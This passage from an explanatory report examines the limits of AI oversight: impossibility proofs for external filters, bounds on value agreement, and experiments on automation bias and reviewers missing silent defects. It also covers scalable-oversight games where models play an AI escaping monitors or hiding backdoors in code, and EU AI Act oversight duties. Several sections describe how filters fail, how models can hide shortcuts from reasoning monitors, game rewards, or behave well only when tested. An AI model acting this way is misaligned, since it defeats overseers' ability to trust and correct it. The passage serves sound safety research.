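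The library proofs suggest that a company could avoid the problem in some areas by leaving the network unverified and accepting only outputs that come with a proof. This works for code with a clear specification, but not for medical advice or a business plan.

### Limits on filters outside the model

Companies often put filters around a model to catch dangerous requests and answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on what such filters can do. Its main result is that, for some language models, no filter that screens prompts before they reach the model and runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

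The result depends on several assumptions, and the situation changes if they don't hold.

The proof applies only when the filter is much faster than the model. It uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but which nobody can solve without a long computation. A model with enough time can uncover what a puzzle hides, while a faster filter can't. The proof doesn't cover a filter with as much computing time as the model, but such a filter would be expensive, and Ball and colleagues ask how anyone would make sure that such a powerful filter was itself safe. They also prove that even a much more powerful filter fails if the model and a malicious user work together, for example by sharing a secret key.

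Innocent prompts must also vary widely, and the filter has to let most of them through. These conditions hold for a general-purpose chatbot, but not for a payments system that accepts only a dozen fixed commands, or for an operator who would rather turn away many honest users than admit one dangerous request.

This proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, which requires that certain calculations have no shortcut. Cryptographers believe this but have not proved it. If somebody found a shortcut, the proof would no longer work, though filtering might still be hard for other reasons.

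The theorems also assume that the filter works from outside the model. Its designers can test prompts on the model during training, but the filter can't fully inspect the model's internal workings when in use. The theorems don't apply to a safeguard that reads those internals while the model is running, so they are a reason to work on such safeguards.

Filters on the model's *answers* have more information, but Ball and colleagues prove that they are limited too. For any language model, there could be a second model whose answers are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's answers. This is true even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The proof assumes that neither the filter nor the model can directly evaluate the standard of harm. When harm is easy to recognise, as with a payment to a blacklisted account, a filter is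 simple to write.

Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't achieve safety. They prove that some models would defeat all such filters, but filters could still work well on the models that companies actually train. Although they acknowledge that the models in their proofs are contrived, they argue that contrived weaknesses often become real ones. In 2016, for example, attackers exploited a seemingly theoretical flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain to steal more than 60 million dollars. That is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, but finding out how many harmful acts a given filter would miss requires measurement.

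### The cost of agreeing on values

Another approach to control is to give an AI system the same goals as people, so that they rarely need to stop it. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication this would take. In his model, N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. They have succeeded when, for each objective, any two agents' estimates of how well things are going differ by at most ε, with a probability above 1 − δ. He proves that in some cases they can't succeed without exchanging a number of bits at least proportional to

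M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives therefore doubles the communication required. Going from two agents to twenty multiplies it by a hundred, while reducing the tolerated disagreement from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. This follows if the list of values is astronomically long, but a list of ten requires only ten times as much communication as a single value, which is a small obstacle.

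He assumes the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, and communicate clearly and honestly, so any difficulty they face is likely to be worse in reality. He shows that such agents can always agree within a maximum number of messages, which grows in proportion to D, the number of different situations a task can involve. If the agents start with the same background beliefs, this maximum no longer depends on D.

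If the agents have limited computing power and noisy communication, the upper limit he can guarantee on the number of computing steps grows enormously. For just two agents with one objective, shared background beliefs and very loose tolerances, his formula gives a limit with about 19 trillion digits. This limit applies to one particular procedure, however, and a better procedure might need far fewer steps.

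Nayebi proves a minimum number of samples for procedures that work by random sampling. When the agents' beliefs differ only about a very rare situation, the number of samples they need can grow exponentially with D. When D is 50, e^D is about 5 × 10²¹. He infers that some reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how people score its behaviour, is inevitable in large enough task spaces. He proposes focusing the sampling on dangerous situations instead of sampling evenly. If a dangerous situation comes up once in a million random tests, testers need about three million tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it, but a tester who knows what to look for can set it up on the first try. Targeted testing doesn't help with dangers that nobody has thought of.

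Agreement is also different from control. Someone can switch off a machine without sharing its views on privacy, and a machine that lied about its estimates could seem to agree while planning something else. Nayebi draws the fairly hopeful lesson from his result that people should carefully choose a short list of values. In related work, he proposes such a list for corrigibility, the disposition to let people correct or shut down a system.

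| Argument | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy's dilemma about who is in charge | Treating control as a guarantee of safety, since people can give bad orders | Control that people may misuse; systems that obey within limits |
| Yampolskiy's complaint that nobody has shown the problem to be solvable | Assuming that control is available | Whether it is; research to find out |
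| The "global control" theorem | Relying on one safe system to make all others safe | Controlling a particular system; making unsafe copies harder to build or spread |
| Alfonseca and colleagues' harm-checker | One procedure that is right about every program and input | Proofs about particular programs; checkers that refuse doubtful cases; small error rates |
| Ball and colleagues on prompt filters | A fast external filter that works for every possible model, if the cryptography holds | Slower filters in some cases; narrow sets of commands; safeguards that read the model's internals |
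| Ball and colleagues on answer filters | An efficient filter for every model and every standard of harm | Harms that are easy to recognise; filters that work on actual models |
| Nayebi's communication bound | Cheap agreement on an enormous list of values | Agreement on a short list; control without agreement |
| Nayebi's sampling bound | Finding every rare danger by random sampling | Tests aimed at known dangers |

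## How well oversight works when it is measured

Impossibility results leave room for oversight that works most of the time. Only experiments can show how often a particular kind works, and whether that is often enough. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, provide useful terms for this. They write about AI research that companies are handing over to AI systems, but the terms also fit a hospital or a bank:

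- Oversight demand is how much oversight an activity needs.
- Oversight capacity is how much people could provide, given their expertise, time and tools.
- Oversight achieved is how much they actually provide.

The oversight gap is the difference between the first and the last:

gap = demand − oversight achieved

Capacity limits how much oversight people can achieve, but they may achieve far less. A company can have an excellent monitoring tool and leave it off because it costs money or slows work down. So the gap between demand and achieved oversight widens whenever demand grows by more than achieved oversight, even if capacity is also growing.

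Suppose that AI agents at a laboratory make 1,000 changes a week that need careful review. The staff could review 800 but review only 700, leaving a gap of 300 unreviewed changes. A year later the agents make 4,000 such changes a week. New tools have doubled the staff's capacity to 1,600, and they review 1,400. They are doing twice as much oversight, but the gap has grown to 2,600. Even with only 1,000 changes a week, the gap could grow to 400 if the staff came to trust the new tools and reviewed only 600.

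Chan and colleagues give reasons why the gap could widen or narrow. Automated researchers work fast, may make more errors than people, and could raise the stakes of each decision by speeding up progress, all of which increases the demand for oversight. Companies might also employ fewer human researchers, and those who remain could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. But AI systems keep extensive logs, and companies can monitor them continuously in a way that human staff would not accept. Automation could also free researchers to spend more time on oversight, unless they use that time to make AI more capable. Chan and colleagues don't predict which effects will be larger, but propose 14 metrics for finding out.

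Demand is hard to measure because it depends partly on how much speed or money people will give up for safety. Chan and colleagues therefore track changes in demand rather than its absolute level. The bank that wanted AI agents to handle payments had a definite figure of at most 10 missed harmful acts a year. An organisation without such a figure may be able to tell that its oversight gap is growing, but not how large it is.

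### What an overseer needs

Appointing someone to watch an AI system adds to the capacity to control it only if that person can do the job. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose that human overseers are effective if and only if they meet four conditions. An overseer can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the other three.

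The first is causal power, meaning that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Overseers lack it if the stop button doesn't work or if their workplace ignores their objections by default. People seem to notice when they lack this power. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had a meaningful choice.

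Overseers also need epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose how to reduce it. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment in which physicians received AI advice with an explanation of the particular diagnosis. Their diagnoses were correct 92.8 percent of the time when the advice was correct, and 23.6 percent when it was wrong. The explanations evidently did not help them tell good advice from bad. One of the researchers said these explanations made physicians trust the AI more quickly whether or not it was correct.

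Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. This overseer may have a working stop button and know when to press it, but be thinking about something else when the button is needed.

The last condition is fitting intentions, because the overseer has to want to reduce the risk. One regular AI user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described a different aim when rushed: "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality." A badly designed job can also weaken good intentions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds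 per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Sterz and colleagues think that the first three conditions are jointly enough to make a person morally responsible. If so, a company that appoints an overseer and gives them a stop button that doesn't work has no safeguard and nobody it can fairly blame when something goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, since they give people the responsibility for preventing harm without the means. They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and say researchers do not yet understand the conditions for achieving this. The four conditions are therefore best used as a checklist before measuring results.

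### People who check AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it. A randomised crossover trial measured it among 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals, who examined 200 knee scans for a torn ligament. Each clinician read every scan twice, 14 days apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without, in random order. The researchers counted a case of automation bias whenever a clinician was right without the AI but wrong after seeing its wrong diagnosis.

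Automation bias occurred in 132 of the 8,000 readings with AI, and accounted for 45.5 percent of the 290 mistakes that the clinicians made with its help. The same clinicians made about 1,000 mistakes without AI. Their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 percent with it, because it corrected them 833 times. The 45.5 percent share is large partly because the AI had prevented most of the other mistakes, so it does not show that the AI was harmful overall.

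The clinicians had the final say, so the trial also shows how well they oversaw the AI. Alone, the AI was right about 91 percent of the time, better than the average clinician working alone but worse than clinicians using it. When the AI was wrong, the clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in about two thirds of cases. When the AI was right, they went wrong less than 1 percent of the time. They also read scans faster with the AI, taking 9.4 seconds per scan instead of 14.

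Even so, on the scans that the AI got wrong, they were right about 77 percent of the time without its advice and 67 percent with it. They lost about a quarter of the correct diagnoses they had made alone on those scans. They seemed unaware of this. The researchers interviewed 20 of them, chosen at random, and all 20 denied that the AI had misled them.

Wrong advice did more damage in two studies of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. They first read 10 mammograms with correct suggestions, which established trust, and then 40 more, 12 of them with wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. Very experienced readers did better, but their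 share still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. In the other study, led by Yan Chen and published in *Radiology*, the AI sometimes failed to flag a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that these failures reduced the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, by 32 percentage points. The readers' eyes also rested on the images less often, which suggests that they searched less carefully.

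None of these figures is a general rate of automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues made up the suggestions instead of using a real AI system, and made them wrong more than three times as often as the knee system was. People might learn to distrust a system that is wrong so often, but the ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged them to trust it. The effect of wrong advice probably depends on how hard the images are, how much the readers already trust the system, and what they stand to lose by being wrong, which in a laboratory is very little.

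One remedy is to hide the advice most likely to mislead. In the knee trial, clinicians did worse with the AI than without it when it put the probability of a torn ligament at roughly 5 to 53 percent. The researchers estimated that withholding the AI's diagnoses when they were more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them would reduce automation bias by 41.7 percent. They calculated this by substituting the diagnoses clinicians had made alone, and did not run the trial again. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that using a second model to withhold such advice can improve the joint performance of people and AI. The second model oversees the first, so clinicians do not have to recognise the first model's least reliable predictions themselves.

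### People who check the work of AI agents

A clinician reading a scan at least knows there is a diagnosis to make, but someone who uses an AI agent often receives finished work that appears fine and must first decide whether to examine it at all.

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people a coding agent and six programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third, it had a defect that an automatic check exposed. In the remaining third, it had a silent defect, which the check missed but which broke a less obvious requirement. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

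Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed in defective code, they rated their confidence that it met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, but experience of using AI agents made no difference. Participants fixed 28 percent in the first half of the session and 51 percent in the second. Between the halves they saw how their first three solutions had turned out, so they may have learned from their mistakes, or simply improved with practice.

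A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But those 11 tasks came from only six people, and across the whole study, participants were no better at finding silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

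The study also shows how hard it is to tell from the outside whether someone is overseeing an agent well. Eye movements, heart measurements and the amount of typing did not reliably indicate who would catch a defect. People who caught one spent a larger share of the task not typing (62 percent, compared with 43 percent), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), though they may have spent some of that time repairing the defect.

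A company that counts completed reviews, or asks reviewers how confident they are, could therefore record a high level of oversight while most silent defects get through. Two of the metrics Chan and colleagues propose avoid this problem. A company can instruct an AI system to sabotage work in a sealed test environment and count how often its safeguards catch the sabotage. It can also re-examine finished work later and compare how many defects survived different levels of review. The sabotage test measures capacity, since staff and tools may perform differently on an ordinary day. Re-examining finished work comes closer to measuring the gap, but it takes more effort and counts only the defects that somebody eventually finds.

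### Weaker AI systems that oversee stronger ones

People can't keep up with agents that work much faster than they do, so researchers have looked for ways to have AI systems help oversee them. Scalable oversight is the effort to let weaker but trusted overseers, human or machine, supervise stronger systems.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how its success depends on the difference in capability. They had language models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to defeat oversight and a "Guard" tries to prevent this. From the results they gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind that chess players have, one for each role. If G is the Guard's rating and H is Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

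P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard wins half its games when its rating equals its opponent's, 24 percent when it is rated 200 points lower, 9 percent at 400 points lower, and 1 percent at 800 points lower.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise steadily, and level off once there is nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses. Skill at a simple counting game followed this pattern.

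When the difference in ability is large, one option is to divide it into steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the steps' probabilities of success multiply. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and the Guard's and Houdini's ratings rise point for point with general ability. If models of equal ability are evenly matched in the game, a single step succeeds 9 percent of the time and two steps of 200 points succeed 6 percent of the time (24 percent of 24 percent). But if the rules give the Guard a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability, one step succeeds 76 percent of the time and two steps 83 percent. So dividing the difference helps only when the game favours the overseer when abilities are equal.

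Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results of four games and calculated the success rate for a 400-point difference in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | What Houdini does | What the Guard does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two debaters argue for opposite answers | Judges which answer is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Poses as a villager while eliminating the others | Five villagers try to identify the impostor and vote it out | 13.5% |
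| Backdoor Code | Hides a flaw in a working program | Inspects the program for hidden functions | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Plays an AI system trying to escape from a company | Plays the monitor trying to stop it | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate is much higher than the others, at least partly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas a Guard that played at random would almost never win the other games. The rates fall further as the difference in ability grows, though Debate's levels off at about 50 percent.

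The trends within the games are more encouraging for overseers than these rates. In Debate and Wargames, only the Guards did better when they were cleverer. In Mafia, both sides did, but the Guards improved faster. Backdoor Code was the only game where Houdinis gained more than Guards from being cleverer, and they gained by producing working flaws more often, not by hiding them better.

The calculated rates are a poor guide to the chance of controlling a real superintelligence. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and they misbehaved because the researchers told them to. Playing an escaping AI is much easier than escaping. The hidden flaws were often obvious to people, so real sabotage could be harder to catch. Two real debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge. Finally, the calculation assumes that the fitted lines will not level off.

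Other experiments suggest that the form of oversight matters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several that compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and a weaker judge asks questions. Judges were less accurate with an adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with two debaters. When the advisers were human, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. But *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank oversight methods for agents in commercial use. Rewarding each correct step of reasoning works well in mathematics, where people can check the steps, but much of what agents do has no answers to check against.

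#### Holding violations to a target

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, developed a method that aims for a tolerable rate of failure. A strong agent proposes several actions and scores each one by its own preferences. One of the options is always a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers also score the actions, and each action a receives a penalty Δ(a) equal to the total amount by which their scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback. The system then takes the action with the highest value of

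U(a) − λΔ(a)

where U(a) is the agent's own score and λ sets how cautious the system is. If an action turns out to have caused a violation, λ goes up, and after a safe action it goes down a little. With a target of 5 percent, one violation raises λ by 19 times as much as one safe action lowers it, so the rate of violations settles at around one in twenty.

In tests on software tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that the researchers had made hostile, and the rate of violations stayed close to the target. The rate also stayed close to the target in text-based games that tempt an agent to behave unethically. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate will not exceed the target, even if circumstances change adversarially, as long as enough caution eventually stops harmful actions.

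That condition matters a great deal with a very capable agent. If every overseer scores an action the same as the fallback, its penalty is zero, so raising λ can't prevent it. The method also needs somebody to notice violations after they happen, because an unnoticed violation counts as a safe action and makes the system less cautious. It suits repeated, repairable mistakes, because a low average rate of violations isn't enough if a single one is catastrophic. Doing nothing is also an unsafe fallback for some systems, such as one landing an aircraft.

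Overseers can also step in while an agent is working. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five AI supervisors that watched agents and could interrupt them. After a deduction for interruptions, the best supervisor prevented 29.1 points of damage, and a small open-weight model prevented 27.5. These two reasoned longest before each decision, so longer reasoning may partly make up for smaller size. The experiment doesn't show whether weak supervisors can handle a strong agent that fails, because all the failures came from the three weaker agents. The supervisors raised false alarms 18 percent of the time when the strongest agent was succeeding, and 8 percent of the time when the weaker agents were.

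### Good results without good oversight

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Training could accidentally make this reasoning less informative. Suppose a company means to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty also applies whenever the model mentions a shortcut in its reasoning. The model can then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Before training, it might take 100 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks and mention 90 of them. Afterwards, it might take 80 and mention 30.

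An overseer who relied on the reasoning alone would think that shortcuts had fallen by two thirds, when they had fallen by a fifth. The number of shortcuts hidden from the overseer would have risen from 10 to 50. The company could discover this only with another way to detect shortcuts, which is a good reason not to depend on a single method.

A clean safety record can also be misleading, since a system may have done no serious harm only because it isn't capable of any. A fence that has kept in every foal may not keep in a horse, which can jump higher. Similarly, if a company's models have caused no catastrophe mainly because their capabilities are limited, their record is little evidence that the company's oversight could contain a more capable model.

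### What measurements can say about feasibility

When people succeed at oversight in a test, they show that it is feasible for them, with that system and under those conditions. The clinicians in the knee trial can catch about two thirds of that AI system's mistakes, and it takes them less time than reading the scans alone. Failure in a test is weaker evidence that oversight is infeasible. The programmers missed most of the silent defects, but the more skilled ones missed fewer, and the whole group improved within one session. To show that a task is infeasible, researchers would need evidence that better training, more time or better tools would not be enough.

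The value of partial success depends on how much oversight is needed. Catching 39 percent of defects is useful if each one would only annoy a few customers, but it would be nowhere near enough for a program that runs a reactor, where even one missed defect might be unacceptable.

A trend across a few tests is compatible with very different futures. Suppose that a monitor misses 1 percent of harmful acts by one generation of models, 2 percent by the next and 4 percent by the one after. These results fit two patterns equally well. If the rate keeps doubling, the monitor will miss 32 percent three generations later. If the increases, so far 1 and 2 percentage points, continue as 3, 4 and 5, it will miss 16 percent. The monitor's makers might also improve it, or a new model might learn to evade it completely.

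Tests of oversight may also become more misleading as systems become more capable. Chan and colleagues note that the most advanced models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A model that behaves well only during tests would make its overseers look more successful than they are, and this error would grow as the model got better at recognising tests.

Finally, nearly all of these experiments relied on somebody knowing the right answer. Surgeons had looked inside many of the knees, and the researchers had planted the defects in the code. If an AI system does work that no expert can check, its overseers cannot count the mistakes they miss. They could still plant failures they understand and see whether they catch them, but a far more capable system might fail in ways nobody had thought to plant.

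## Laws that require human oversight

Lawmakers have required human oversight of AI before researchers have established how well it works. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has the most detailed requirements. They apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, or that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed these requirements until December 2027 at the earliest, partly because the technical standards for meeting them were not ready.

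### What the AI Act demands

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
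- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button, or something similar, that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A waiver does not reduce the damage that a false match at the border can do.

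The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, its own duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities, and stop using the system.

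Together, the two articles cover most of the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues think an overseer needs. They do less to keep the overseer attentive. A provider can put a warning about automation bias on the screen, but the warning may do little to help people who, like the clinicians in the knee trial, don't notice when a machine has misled them.

People must be able to oversee the system "effectively", so if nobody can, the provider can't comply by adding more screens and buttons. Oversight must also be "commensurate" with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The duty therefore grows as a system does more on its own, and it doesn't shrink if oversight becomes harder at the same time.

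Other phrases allow for difficulty. Providers build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", and can leave other measures to the deployer. They have to enable the overseer's abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The aim is to "prevent or minimise" risks, and a minimised risk can still be large. Under INCOSE's rules for writing specifications, "as appropriate and proportionate" is an escape clause and "effectively" lacks a measurable target.

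Even a clear target would be hard to enforce. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, but Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that regulators can observe only procedure, such as whether a company appointed and trained an overseer. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, adds that the ability to oversee decays when the system works well, presumably because overseers get little practice at catching mistakes. He thinks a provider can prove that its human backup is real only by promising to pay when the backup fails.

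Suppose a failure costs a client £100,000, and the client can prove only half of these failures. The provider then has to promise to pay £200,000 per proven failure to cover the client's losses on average. According to Bauer, courts in the United States would reduce this to the actual loss, while English courts might enforce more than the actual loss. Where courts enforce only the actual loss, a provider with excellent overseers may have no convincing way to show that they are excellent.

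### How a risk comes to look settled

A statement of need can turn into an assumption of ability in four steps:

1. Lawmakers identify a risk, for example that a program will wrongly classify a defendant as dangerous.
2. They require a person to oversee the program or make the final decision.
3. They treat the risk as handled.
4. They permit people to use the program.

The third step needs evidence that the overseer will catch enough of the errors. Courts can leave out this evidence too. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, was imperfect. It still let judges consider the scores in sentencing, because judges could use their discretion in each case. But judges may not be able to recognise a bad score, even if they are free to disregard it.

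Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. An agency can get around the restrictions on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Green argues that discretion is also a weak protection, because people are bad at judging when to override an algorithm. He mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening program's errors.

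Green thinks that such policies can legitimise flawed systems. Suppose that a program would wrongly refuse benefits to 1,000 people a year, and legislators will accept no more than 100 wrong refusals. Without an overseer, they would reject the program. They approve it because staff will review every refusal, and they assume that the reviewers will catch 900 of the errors. If the reviewers catch only 400, the program wrongly refuses 600 people whom it would never have assessed if nobody had proposed an overseer. (The staff who decided these cases before may have made mistakes of their own, which a fair comparison would have to count.)

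The overseer is also a convenient person to blame. After a facial recognition program misidentified a man in Detroit and the police wrongly arrested him, the police chief blamed poor detective work. The developer of COMPAS encourages staff to override the program's scores when their professional judgment differs, so it can blame a bad decision on the staff who followed the score.

Green proposes that before an agency may use an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process and could reject it. The agency would probably need to test the oversight again after adoption, because overseers may have less time on an ordinary working day than they had in the trial.

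Defenders of oversight duties can accept much of Green's evidence. Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as a critical and "perhaps final" safeguard against risks that technical measures can't eliminate. They see it as one layer of risk management among several, and it doesn't have to happen when each decision is made. An official who can't tell that a particular refusal is unfair may still notice from several months of records that a program refuses one group far more often than another, and tell the developers to retrain it. Experiments on individual decisions don't measure this benefit.

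A legal duty can also make companies install logs and stop buttons that they would otherwise leave out, and it gives regulators grounds to act before anyone gets hurt. Article 14 requires more than a token human overseer. According to Bauer, the Commission's draft guidelines make clear that a company can't escape the high-risk rules by adding a human who is unable to overturn the output.

Like the case for any partial safeguard, this defence is most convincing when people would use the system anyway. If lawmakers permit the system only because of the reviewers, the defence needs the evidence that Green asks for. Gaube and colleagues themselves say it is still an open question what should happen when effective oversight is infeasible.

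### Agents designed to act alone

Much of an AI agent's appeal is that it carries out many steps without asking for approval at each one. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, describe a "human oversight paradox", in which legal demands for human control conflict with the autonomy of AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the abilities listed in Article 14 assume a framework of control that is hard to establish for agents in practice.

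Having people approve every action an AI agent takes is a poor solution. If an agent takes 5,000 actions a day and each review takes 30 seconds, the company would need six reviewers working eight-hour days, and they might soon start approving actions without reading them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that sending every action to a human reviewer satisfies the letter of Article 14 but defeats its purpose.

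A company could instead write rules that pick out the risky actions. If the rules flagged 100 actions a day, one person could review them in 50 minutes, but the safeguard would depend on the rules flagging the right ones. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) interprets Article 14 as requiring this sort of case-by-case choice about how much oversight to apply. It finds that no existing infrastructure for enforcing rules on agents as they run can do this.

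These difficulties don't make the law contradictory. A law can deliberately conflict with a product's design, as a speed limit does with the design of a very fast car. Article 14 can be read as forbidding providers to sell a system for high-risk uses unless they make effective oversight possible. They can comply by giving the agent less autonomy, by keeping it out of high-risk uses, or by not selling it. An agent that only books restaurants would be unaffected. Providers can also choose how much autonomy to give an agent, and Article 14 reflects this by tying oversight to the "level of autonomy".

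However, it isn't clear which designs the law excludes. The Act's list of prohibited practices doesn't mention agents that nobody can oversee, so any exclusion would depend on how regulators and courts interpret "effectively". *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) observes that research on AI governance describes the legal constraints without specifying which designs would exceed them. Until someone specifies this, a company can sell an agent whose compliance is doubtful and argue later that its oversight was effective enough.

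### Why the EU postponed the duties

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change this in a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the Commission wanted the duties to start only once technical standards were available, with a final deadline of 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates instead. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records its final approval on 29 June 2026 and gives the new dates:

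- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products.

The new law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. According to its official text, standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and so was the setting up of national authorities to supervise companies. Lawmakers thought these delays put the effective application of the duties at risk and would raise compliance costs too much to justify keeping the original date.

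The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that the burden on companies was heavier than expected. Simplification was also a goal in its own right. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, lists the law as one of ten packages for simplifying EU legislation.

The reasons for the delay mainly concern the difficulty of showing compliance, and they don't amount to a finding that effective oversight is impossible. In 2026, standards bodies were still drafting a harmonised standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. A harmonised standard describes technical solutions that authorities will presume to comply with the law. Without it, a company could still build good oversight, but it would be less certain of satisfying a regulator.

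High-risk AI systems need oversight even before the standards are ready, because a hiring program can treat applicants just as unfairly in 2026 as in 2028. Lawmakers postponed the duties and let sales continue, though they could have kept new high-risk systems off the market until the standards were ready.

Some systems may be exempt from the duties for much longer. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A credit-scoring system launched in November 2027 could therefore still be sold to private banks in 2035 without complying with Article 14, although other laws, such as data protection law, would apply.

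### Laws that nobody can obey

Under an old legal maxim, the law does not compel the impossible. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller developed the idea in *The Morality of Law* (1964), where he lists eight ways an attempt to make law can fail. One is to demand what people cannot do. In Fuller's fable, an incompetent king called Rex makes it a crime to cough, sneeze or faint in his presence. Fuller thought the purpose of law is to guide behaviour, and Rex's subjects can't use such a rule to guide theirs.

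Fuller recognized that a good teacher may ask pupils for more than they can manage, in order to stretch them, and then congratulate them on what they did achieve. But when a law demands the impossible, officials must either punish people for failing, which is unjust, or ignore the failure, in which case people learn not to take the law seriously. Regulators would face this choice if they had to enforce an oversight duty that no company could meet, including a technology-forcing rule whose technology was never developed.

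Lon Fuller was more tolerant of strict rules about activities that people choose. The law can hold a company that blasts rock responsible for all the resulting damage, however careful it was, because nobody has to go into the blasting business. An AI provider is more like this company than like the subjects whom Fuller's fictional King Rex forbade to sneeze, because it can choose not to sell its system.

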